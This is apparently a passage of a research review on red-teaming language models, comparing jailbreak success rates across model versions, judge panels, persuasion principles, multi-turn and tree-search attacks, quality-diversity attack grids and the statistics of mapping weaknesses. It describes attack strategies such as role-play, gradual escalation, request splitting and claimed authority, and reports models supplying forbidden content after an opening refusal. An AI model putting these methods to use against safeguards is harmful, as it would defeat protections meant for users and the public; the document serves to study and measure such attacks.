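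This is less of a worry for the ten broad categories, which are large enough, and the assistants have different weak points there too. The pooled ASR on cybersecurity was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. On child safety, tree search succeeded on 18.6% of goals for Opus 4.8, 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1, so the newest model did best. But persuasion's success rate on criminal and economic goals rose from 0.5% on Fable 5 to 15.7% on Fable 5.1. A company that upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and relied on its old test would have missed both the improvement and the deterioration.

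Franco suggests that Opus 4.8 gives way when a goal calls for technical elaboration, and Fable 5.1 when there is a plausible professional reason, such as research or compliance work. This fits the subjects in the table. But the study reports a single rate for all its persuasive messages, so it can't show whether a professional reason worked better on Fable 5.1 than, say, an appeal to authority.

### Judges and attackers

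In Franco's study, a scoring model flagged possible successes during the attack, and five judge models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek then reviewed each one. An attack counted as successful if at least four judges agreed. The first version of the study used three judges, one of which had approved 99–100% of the flagged replies, and reported tree-search success rates of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. With the five-judge panel, the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%. The 3.0-point drop for Opus 4.8 is almost as large as the remaining 3.5-point gap between the two models.

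The five votes are also unequal in practice. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash approved 20.0% of the 6,840 replies that the panel examined, while the others approved between 58.3% and 66.5%. Since Gemini usually voted no, a reply usually needed all four of the other votes to count. Franco kept each judge's verdict and recalculated the pooled rates for every threshold:

| Model | One vote needed | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
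|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold. Fable 5.1, the newest, was the weakest under stricter judging, but Opus 4.8 was slightly worse when one or two votes were enough to count a reply as harmful. Raising the requirement from four votes to five halves Fable 5.1's rate but cuts Opus 4.8's by three-quarters. The two models gave about the same number of replies that at least one judge found harmful, but more of Fable 5.1's were harmful beyond dispute.

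No one has checked the verdicts against human judgement on a large scale, but Franco read a random sample of unanimous successes from the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. Roughly a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the forbidden content. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have scored these as safe. The panel reviewed only replies that the first scoring model had flagged, so the true success rates may be higher.

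A more serious problem for the comparison between versions is that Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that the change should affect all attack families about equally, whereas the gap between the Fable models is large for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search once blank replies are left out. But the study's table lists 9.74% and 12.07% for tree search without blank replies, so the gap isn't zero.

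The assumption behind the argument is also doubtful. In a tree search, the attacker can write several clumsy messages and keep the best, while one-shot persuasion depends on a single message. A better attacker might therefore help persuasion most, which matches the results. Franco's other argument, that Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better than Fable 5 on child safety, is stronger because a better attacker would not cause that. An 18-fold rise also seems large for a change of attacker. Only a rerun of Fable 5 with the newer attacker could show how much of the rise is due to the model, and Franco stands by the direction of the change but not its size.

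The tree searches also differed in which model scored the replies during the search. In the first round, a separate model did the scoring, and the panel later rejected 46% of the successes it had flagged for Opus 4.8 and 40% for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, the attacker did its own scoring, and the panel rejected only 6%. The false successes may have lowered the attack success rates against the older models by ending some searches that would otherwise have found a real success.

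Neither problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both faced the same attacker and scorer. Persuasion succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, and tree search 1.7 times as often. This is the clearest evidence in the study that models can differ in their relative vulnerability to each strategy as well as in overall robustness.

The iterative-refinement results are less useful because the campaign covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it. It was too expensive to run on Fable 5.1. Franco calls Fable 5's 4.70% a lower bound. The number of successes is a lower bound, but the rate could rise or fall once the missing subcategories are included. In the subjects that both campaigns covered, the models again had different weak points. Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on ethical and social harms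 (9.2% against 6.4%) but far better on cybersecurity (0.3% against 18.5%).

### Fifteen models from five developers

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The researchers also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* collects several of the paired results:

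| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer than Amazon's Nova Micro on single prompts but much less safe in conversation. All three Nova models did worse on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of any model, 7.9%. This is evidence that models are vulnerable to different kinds of attack. However, the single-prompt and multi-turn results come from different sets of attacks, so the number of turns may not be the only cause.

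The results by strategy are harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the multi-turn attacks used five families of strategy: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting a request into pieces, and gradual escalation. Within each family, the most and least exposed models were between 80 and 89 points apart. Conley and Chang take this to mean that the strategies mainly reveal differences between models and do little to change the average difficulty.

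In the formula above, $a_m$ is very large and $b_s$ is small. The spread alone is weak evidence about $c_{ms}$, because the same spread would appear if one model did worst under every strategy and another did best. The overall multi-turn rates are already 80 points apart. To find a difference in profile, one would have to subtract each model's overall rate and test whether the remaining differences between strategies are larger than chance would produce. Each model has an average of only 97 conversations across five families, so chance could account for quite a lot of the remaining differences.

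A model's settings can matter as much as its maker. When Conley and Chang switched reasoning on for Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn ASR fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. That drop is slightly larger than the gap between Nova Micro and Gemini 3 Pro, so a model's profile should specify its configuration as well as its name. The tests left out the filters and developer instructions that finished products add.

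Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to news coverage in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account under a headline that gives success rates of up to 88%. That number matches Grok's rate in the May report, which covers many subjects, so it is probably not specific to biological weapons. The five-turn result doesn't help compare the three assistants' profiles because there are no separate rates for each.

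### Cialdini's principles on six open models

Experiments on open models have tested narrower types of persuasion. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) used an uncensored model to rewrite 520 harmful requests seven times each, once for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. They sent the plain and persuasive versions to six models. In the published success rate for persuasion, a request counts as successful if any of its seven versions worked, while the plain request had only one try.

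Part of the increase could therefore come from the larger attack budget. If a plain request succeeds with probability $p$, seven independent tries would achieve at most $1-(1-p)^7$ of the goals. The figure would be lower if some goals are harder than others, because most of the extra tries would go to the hard goals, where they rarely succeed. The table includes this upper bound.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Ceiling for seven plain tries | Any of seven persuasive versions | Most and least effective principle |
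|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% | Scarcity, reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% | Scarcity, reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% | Scarcity, authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% | Authority, reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% | Unity, reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% | Authority, reciprocity |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, persuasion beat the ceiling, so the wording must have helped. On the other three, the results can't rule out that the extra tries accounted for most of the effect. That would be surprising, because Jordan found that models usually treat a repeated request the same way each time. A control with seven plain rewordings would have settled the question.

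The order of the principles varies between models, with authority first on two of them and last on Llama 3. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam call these orders persuasive fingerprints. The orders are also quite similar, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.60 across the six models (0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones). Reciprocity is last on five of the models, and commitment is fifth or sixth on all six.

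Commitment did best in both Wharton experiments. It probably did poorly here because the whole appeal had to fit into one message, whereas the Wharton attacker first got a real answer to an easier question. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that the six open models resist commitment.

The models may also agree because the same program wrote the messages for all of them. If it wrote weak appeals to reciprocity, reciprocity would rank low on every model. This problem affects differences between models less, since the rewriting did not depend on the target. But the rankings use a score from 0 to 1 for how informative each harmful reply was, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 averaged only 0.07 and 0.08, so the order of the seven principles on those two models probably depends on very small differences. The experiment also used only one rewriter and one set of requests.

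### When the attacker chooses the strategy

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, trained attacker models to choose a strategy at each turn of a conversation from the 40 techniques in the taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues. Conversations lasted up to five turns, and the attacker had to declare its strategy at each one. Two independent judge models agreed that 85.7% of the messages they checked used the declared strategy.

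The targets were four small open models, old by 2026 standards, and the attacks succeeded on 87.3% of goals on average. Feng and colleagues measured a model's susceptibility to a strategy as the share of the strategy's uses that produced a success, counting only turns up to the first success in each conversation. They drew no conclusions about strategies used fewer than 15 times on a model.

| Model | What worked | Breadth |
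|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Storytelling (47%), with little else contributing | 1.08 bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Storytelling (63%), logical appeal (47%), evidence (34%) | 1.47 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logical appeal (53%), storytelling (38%); evidence only 10%, shared values 2% | 1.56 bits |
| Mistral-7B | The widest range, including appeals to commitment and relationships | 1.78 bits |

Breadth is the Shannon entropy of the strategies that produced the successes,

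$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of successful conversations in which strategy $c$ made the breakthrough. Raising 2 to the power of $H$ gives an equivalent number of equally common strategies, which is about 2.1 for Gemma and 3.4 for Mistral. Gemma's 95% interval, from 0.87 to 1.26 bits, separates it from the others. Those three overlap, so their order is uncertain.

Feng and colleagues suggest matching personalities for the models, describing Llama as a rationalist, Qwen as moved by credibility, Gemma as dependent on narrative and Mistral as broadly persuadable. They call this a conjecture because the attacker chose the strategies. A strategy can be missing from a model's profile because the attacker learned to prefer another. The attacker never used 13 of the 40 strategies on any model. One of these was scarcity of supply, although scarcity was the most effective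 of Cialdini's principles on three of the six models in the fingerprint experiment.

Entropy, the measure of breadth, has the same weakness. If an attacker always opened with a story and always succeeded, the entropy would be zero, even if the model would have given way to any strategy. Something close to this may have happened, since the first turn alone succeeded on 63% to 71% of goals. The attacker's training rewarded early success, so its speed reflects that training as well as the models' weaknesses.

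Dividing successes by uses corrects for how often the attacker chose a strategy, but not for when. Suppose that 60 of 100 goals can be achieved with any persuasive message and the other 40 with none. An attacker that always starts with storytelling and tries logical appeal if that fails will succeed in 60 of 100 uses of storytelling and none of 40 uses of logical appeal. The strategies are equally good, but the attacker uses logical appeal only on the goals that storytelling could not achieve.

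Feng and colleagues see some support for the profiles in how well attackers transfer between models. An attacker trained against Gemma succeeded on 84.6% of goals against the other three models, while one trained against Mistral succeeded on 57.2%. They attribute the difference to the Mistral attacker having learned appeals to commitment and relationships that don't work on the other models. But these appeals made up only 7.8% of the successes against Mistral, so losing all of them would have lowered the attacker's success rate only slightly. Its actual success rate against Gemma averaged about 42% over the three test sets, compared with 81% for the attacker trained on Gemma.

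Mistral was the easiest model to attack, so a simpler explanation is that its attacker never had to become very good. The averages also exaggerate the difference, because the Mistral attacker's three new targets included the two hardest models, while the Gemma attacker's included the two easiest.

Feng and colleagues propose a randomised test to measure the models' weaknesses separately from the attacker's habits. The tester would stop conversations at comparable points and assign the next strategy at random, or keep the conversation so far fixed and swap in different strategies. Easy and hard goals would then be spread evenly across strategies, apart from chance. A strong outside model would write each message, since the trained attacker may write poor messages for strategies it rarely uses. Repeating the test at every turn would show whether a strategy that fails as an opening works later.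 Testing 40 strategies at five turns on four models would involve 800 combinations. Even with 15 messages for each, or 12,000 in all, a measured success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way.

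## How do red-teamers map one model's weaknesses?

To learn why a model answers requests it normally refuses, a red-teamer starts with a refused request, guesses what would change the answer, varies one feature of the message, records the result and repeats. Suppose a model refuses a medical question from an anonymous user but answers when the user claims to be a nurse. The model may be responding to the profession, to the legitimate purpose the claim suggests, or just to the longer message. The tester can check these explanations separately by replacing the nurse with an engineer, stating a purpose without a profession, and adding neutral text of the same length. The medical question has to stay the same throughout, since Jordan's rewrites showed how readily models answer a softened request.

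Testers who change one feature of a message at a time can miss features that work only in combination. A claimed profession and a story might work only together, and a tester who tried each separately would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of four features, each present or absent, takes 16 versions of the message, and each additional feature doubles that number.

### What practitioners do

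In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them described the work as exploring a space of possible prompts far too large to search completely. They judged a search by its success rate, its coverage (how much of the space it reached) and its diversity (how much the attacks differ from each other). Several warned that coverage means little without diversity, because many prompts differ by only a few words. One had found that a popular dataset with over 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings.

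The interviews also show that testers differ in how much they categorise in advance. People who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. Of two who collected real conversations, one fixed 22 categories beforehand and the other sorted the conversations into six types afterwards. Fixed categories make results easier to compare, but they leave out any harm that nobody thought of. Sorting afterwards can catch such a harm, but it relies on the sorter's judgement.

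Nineteen of the 22 participants worked with single-turn attacks, so most weren't studying how a model behaves after its first refusal. This may not be typical of professional testers, since 15 of the participants were PhD students and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, told The Verge in May 2026 that it profiles models the way interrogators profile suspects. A fair test of the vendor's claim would be to write down a model's profile first, use it to predict which untried strategies will work on that model, and check whether these predictions are more accurate than ones based only on each strategy's average success rate.

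### Filling a grid automatically

Automated mapping starts with a grid, typically with persuasion strategies or other attack styles along one side and kinds of harm along the other. Each cell holds the best attack of its type found so far. A program picks an attack from the grid, changes it, sends the new version to the target and has a judge score the reply. The new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. This is quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each type rather than only the best overall.

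Rainbow Teaming introduced this approach to attacks on language models in 2024, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method. Earlier automated attackers tended to find one trick that worked and repeat it with small variations, which produces a high success rate but reveals only one weakness.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, went a step further and trained the attackers to fill the grid. Theirs has 11 attack styles and 14 categories of harm, which makes 154 cells. The styles include claimed authority, emotional manipulation and role-play, alongside misspellings, slang and the plain request. In each training step, an attacker model gets a cell to aim for, with category $c$ and style $s$. Its reward for an attack $x$ that draws the reply $y$ is

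$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\,\big]$$

where $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the reply belongs to the right category of harm, $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the attack has the right style, and $r(x, y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply is unsafe. Because the three are multiplied, an attacker earns little by repeating a trick from another cell. If an attack has a 90% chance of being unsafe and certainly falls in the right category, but looks only 10% like role-play, it scores 0.09 as a role-play attack.

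Wang and colleagues measure a finished grid in two ways. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack, whether or not it succeeds, and the QD-score is the sum of the harm scores in all the cells. A grid with a failed attack in each of its 154 cells would have 100% coverage but a QD-score close to zero. The paper reports improvements of 27.6% in coverage and 26.0% in QD-score over earlier ways of training attackers.

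Others define coverage by whether attacks succeed. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) count a category of threat as covered only if at least one attack exceeds a detection threshold. Their search must meet minimum levels of coverage and diversity. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 vulnerabilities in six categories, compared with 12 for human experts and 18 for templates on the same number of queries. These are the developers' own figures for a single target. Using the same number of queries for each method also favours a program, which can send a query with almost no effort, over a person who stops to think between attempts.

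### What filled and empty cells show

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports the same kind of search on three models and shows why coverage and vulnerability need separate numbers. The coverage percentages match a grid of 625 cells, so one can calculate what share of the filled cells held a real failure.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63% | 36% | 72% |
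| Cells counted as vulnerabilities | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities as a share of filled cells | 94% | 64% | 0% |
| Highest harm score (maximum 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

GPT-5 mini had the fullest grid and no vulnerabilities. GPT-OSS-20B had the emptiest grid, but nearly two-thirds of its filled cells were failures. The search did not reach 64% of GPT-OSS-20B's grid, so nobody knows how the model would respond there.

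*Manifold of Failure* calls GPT-5 mini's result the ideal outcome, a space that is well covered and uniformly safe. But in the Wharton experiment, the same model often complied after a preliminary question. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different requests and judges, and many of the Wharton replies may have been only partly compliant. Still, a grid without vulnerabilities shows only that one search with one attacker found none.

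Even a cell with a successful attack gives little information about how often such attacks work, because it records only the best result. One success in a thousand attempts looks the same as ten out of ten. The search can also record false successes when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and the program makes 100 attempts in a cell where the model never fails. The chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, and the program will keep that attack as the best in its cell. Red-teamers therefore need to resend the attacks in the finished grid and have a different judge score the new replies.

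An empty cell can mean several things. The model may have withstood every attempt, or the program may have made hardly any. The attacker may be too weak to write that kind of attack. This is a real possibility for Wang and colleagues, whose attackers start from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The judge that sorts attacks by style may have put a good one in the wrong cell. Some combinations may be almost impossible to write.

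Several of these explanations could apply to *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), which reports a search on models from three developers. Its grid combines six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length, and the search filled 36 of the 216 cells. A long encoded conversation can't fit into the shortest range, so some cells could probably never fill. The search ran for 30 generations with 30 prompts in each, or about 900 prompts, which is only about four per cell if they were spread evenly. When $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

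$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 53% after four failures, 9.5% after 30 and about 1% after 300.

The three models had different profiles in this search. GPT-4o-mini, already an old model by then, was weakest against hypothetical and multi-turn attacks, and Gemini against direct and multi-turn ones, while Claude scored uniformly low. The models refused attacks based on authority outright, but those attacks used only one version of authority, a supposed override of the system's instructions. The famous expert in the Wharton experiment and the claims of ownership in the Talos logs would also count as authority, and both had some success.

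### Instructions shape the map

The search also depends on what red-teamers think they are looking for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never defined harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

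Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They started with five sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the kind of harm, the middle ones named a subtype, and the most detailed named one particular harm.

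The red-teamers were AI agents. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with PAIR, which rewrites a request after each refusal. The design called for 22,500 attacks across five open models, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) below is per attack, averaged over all five targets.

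| Property of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Vague 18.3%, middle 16.1%, detailed 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the subject. For physical harm, the ASR against GLM-5.2, the largest target, fell from 13.9% with vague instructions to about 5% with the two more specific levels. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals, while a broad instruction lets the attacker find a harm the model is less likely to refuse. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest ASR, 22.7% across all targets. But the most detailed level included only one specific harm per subject, so the difference may come from the choice of harms rather than the amount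 of detail.

The result for worked examples is the largest but comes from the weakest experimental design. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals they came from. The 7-point gap is therefore a difference between a few organisations' instructions, which also differ in tone, rules and much else. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this. A better experiment would add examples to all five originals and compare each with its own unchanged version.

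The significance tests probably also overstate the evidence. The statistical model accounts for differences between targets, kinds of harm and the five originals, but not between the 45 versions, even though all 100 attacks from one version share its wording and may succeed or fail together. For the level of detail, the experiment in effect compares 15 versions with 15 others, and chance differences in wording could easily produce a gap of one or two points. The main patterns reappeared when Feffer and colleagues used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. This makes a quirk of the original attacker model a less likely explanation, but these runs used the same five originals.

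Feffer and colleagues find that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, a change in the kind of harm by 1.24, and a change of original by 1.16 once examples and definitions are taken into account. Starting from an ASR of 17%, these would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19%. They conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. This conclusion depends on counting the kind of harm as part of the instructions, but a model can be weaker on one kind of harm than on another, and a map is supposed to measure that difference.

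The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that two teams testing the same model can get different maps of its weaknesses because their instructions differ. Their reports should therefore include, or at least describe, those instructions. How strongly instructions affect human red-teamers remains unknown, because people may ignore or reinterpret directions that a program follows closely.

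### How many trials a map needs

To learn how often each kind of attack works, a tester has to make a planned number of attempts in every cell and count the successes. The number needed rises quickly as the difference of interest shrinks. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials for each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

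Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% significance level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 trials per cell. A map of 40 strategies, 10 kinds of harm and 3 models has 1,200 cells, so it needs over 500,000 trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeats of one prompt are not, because models usually answer them all the same way, as Jordan found. If a tester sends $m$ repeats of each prompt and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the effective number of trials is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 43 prompts sent 10 times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 430 trials give only as much information as about 78 independent ones. Sending 430 different prompts once each would give a much better estimate.

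A large map also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester maps the three models twice, a month apart, and compares the two values in each cell. If nothing has changed, about 60 of the 1,200 cells will still differ significantly at the 5% level. If 60 cells really have gone from 5% to 10%, the test will find about 48 of them but also flag about 57 of the other 1,140, so more than half of the reported changes will be wrong.

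The worst cell on a map is especially misleading as evidence of the model's greatest weakness. If the true success rate is 5% in every cell and each cell gets 100 trials, the highest of the 1,200 measured rates will typically be about 13% by chance alone.

One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 1,200. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the comparison then needs about 1,340 trials per cell, or 1.6 million for each map. Feffer and colleagues use the slightly more lenient Holm correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the rest. That works well for their handful of comparisons but saves few trials on a map with over a thousand comparisons.

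Pooling results across the 10 kinds of harm reduces the number of trials. If the tester needs only the average success of each strategy on each model, 43 trials per kind of harm add up to 430 for each strategy and model, and the whole map takes about 52,000 trials. But an average can hide a strategy that works very well on one kind of harm and fails on the others.

Hierarchical models are a compromise between separate cells and full pooling. They estimate each cell from its own results and from those of related cells, and rely more on the related cells when the cell has few trials of its own. In a simple version, a cell with $x$ successes in $n$ trials gets the estimate

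$$\hat{p} = \frac{x + k\,\bar{p}}{n + k}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the related cells and $k$ is larger the more alike those cells are. Take an average of 5% and $k = 50$. A cell with 5 successes in 20 trials has a raw rate of 25% but an estimate of 10.7%. With 50 successes in 200 trials, the raw rate is the same and the estimate is 21%. This removes many of the flukes, although it also understates a real weakness in a cell with few trials, especially if the cells around it are strong.

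A confirmatory second round can deal with that problem. The tester could spend 100 trials on each cell, then retest only the 40 most suspicious cells with new prompts. With a correction for 40 comparisons instead of 1,200, each retested cell needs about 910 trials. The two rounds together take about 156,000 trials per map, less than a third of the original plan. The tester has to analyse the second round separately, because the first-round results for the chosen cells are too high on average. The tester will also miss some real weaknesses, since a cell that looked safe by luck in the first round is never retested.

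### How long a map lasts

A map describes one version of a model with particular settings. An update can strengthen a model in one area and weaken it in another, as Fable 5.1 seems to show, and switching reasoning on or off can change its weaknesses too. Developers can also change a product's filters or hidden instructions without changing the model's name. Research on these maps is slower than these changes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution*, for example, covers models available in January 2026 but appeared in June.

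A new attack can also make a map of a model's weaknesses obsolete, even if the model stays the same. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that no dataset can ever be representative because the risks are "kind of a moving target".

This doesn't establish a fixed period for which a map stays accurate, and a tester has more reason to check it after every known change to the model than once a year. Resending the best attack from each cell takes little work and shows which old weaknesses remain. It can't show whether the update has created new ones, because the attacks were chosen for their success against the old version.

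To look for new weaknesses, the tester has to search some cells from scratch. If an update has weakened a model in 5% of the cells, a random sample of $k$ cells has a $1 - 0.95^k$ chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance requires 59 cells. At 430 trials each, that is about 25,000 trials, or 15% of the 172,000 needed to remap one model fully with 40 strategies and 10 kinds of harm. Allowing for false alarms among the 59 comparisons would take still more trials. A smaller check would spread 430 trials over all 400 cells. It would usually detect a rise in the overall rate from 5% to 10%, but would miss an update that made some cells better and others worse.

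## What does an attacker gain by adapting rather than repeating?

Extra attempts raise the success rate by themselves, so to measure what adapting adds, a tester has to also run the same attacker with the same number of attempts but no feedback. Few studies do this, and two from 2026 that did got opposite results.

### The loop behind an adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more messages, scores the target's replies, selects the attempts worth building on, and updates whatever produces the next proposals. Attackers differ in the feedback they use and in what they change in response to it.

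A human red-teamer can often tell from the full reply why the model refused, but a search program needs a numerical score. In the search that Nasr and colleagues ran, a language model wrote variations on earlier attempts and the program kept the ones that scored well. When a filter guarded the target, the program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which separated near misses from attempts that were nowhere close. A trained attacker is a language model whose weights are updated using the score as a reward, so what it learns on one goal can help with others.

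Some attacks also need the probabilities the target assigns to its words, or access to its internal workings, which users of a chat product don't have. Any attacker that learns from an automated judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

An attacker that only repeats skips the update step. It can resend the same text and rely on randomness in the target's replies, or write a new message from the same instructions each time. Writing new messages is the fairer comparison for an adaptive attacker model, which also varies its wording.

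### Three success rates

Suppose a test has $n$ goals, and a fixed list contains one prewritten text $x_i$ for each goal $y_i$. With target $f$ and judge $c$, the success rate on the list is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{list}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[c(f(x_i), y_i) = 1\big]$$

Now let $p_i$ be the chance that one fresh attempt by an attacker achieves goal $i$. If the attacker makes $k$ independent attempts, they all fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so

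$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

For an adaptive attacker, the chance can change with every attempt. Let $q_{i,t}$ be the chance that attempt $t$ achieves goal $i$ when all the earlier attempts have failed. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adapt}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-q_{i,t})\Big]$$

The gain from adapting is $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adapt}}(k) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(k)$. It is zero for a single attempt, since the attacker has no feedback yet. Successes that come before any feedback add nothing to the gain, and these probably include many of the tree searches in Franco's study that succeeded at the first step. The gain can be negative, because an attacker that keeps revising a poor first message may do worse than one that starts over.

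Comparisons of adaptive attacks with fixed lists usually report a larger difference, which has three parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adapt}}(k)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{list}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adapt}}(k)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(k)}_{\text{feedback}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(k)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(1)}_{\text{extra attempts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rep}}(1)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{list}}}_{\text{new texts}}$$

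Only the part labelled "feedback" is due to adaptation during the attack.

### What repetition alone can do

A model's success rate for single attempts does not determine its rate for many. In each of these cases, the average attempt succeeds 2% of the time:

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every goal | 2% | 64% |
| 20% on a tenth of the goals, zero on the rest | 2% | 10% |
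| 100% on 2% of the goals, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% |

The 64% is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, which is the ceiling for 50 independent repeats with a 2% average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between goals. With shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the success rate after a large number $N$ of attempts is approximately

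$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts help less. Suppose two attacks have each achieved half of the goals after 100 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the attack with $\alpha = 0.4$ will have achieved about 80% and the one with $\alpha = 0.1$ about 60%. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

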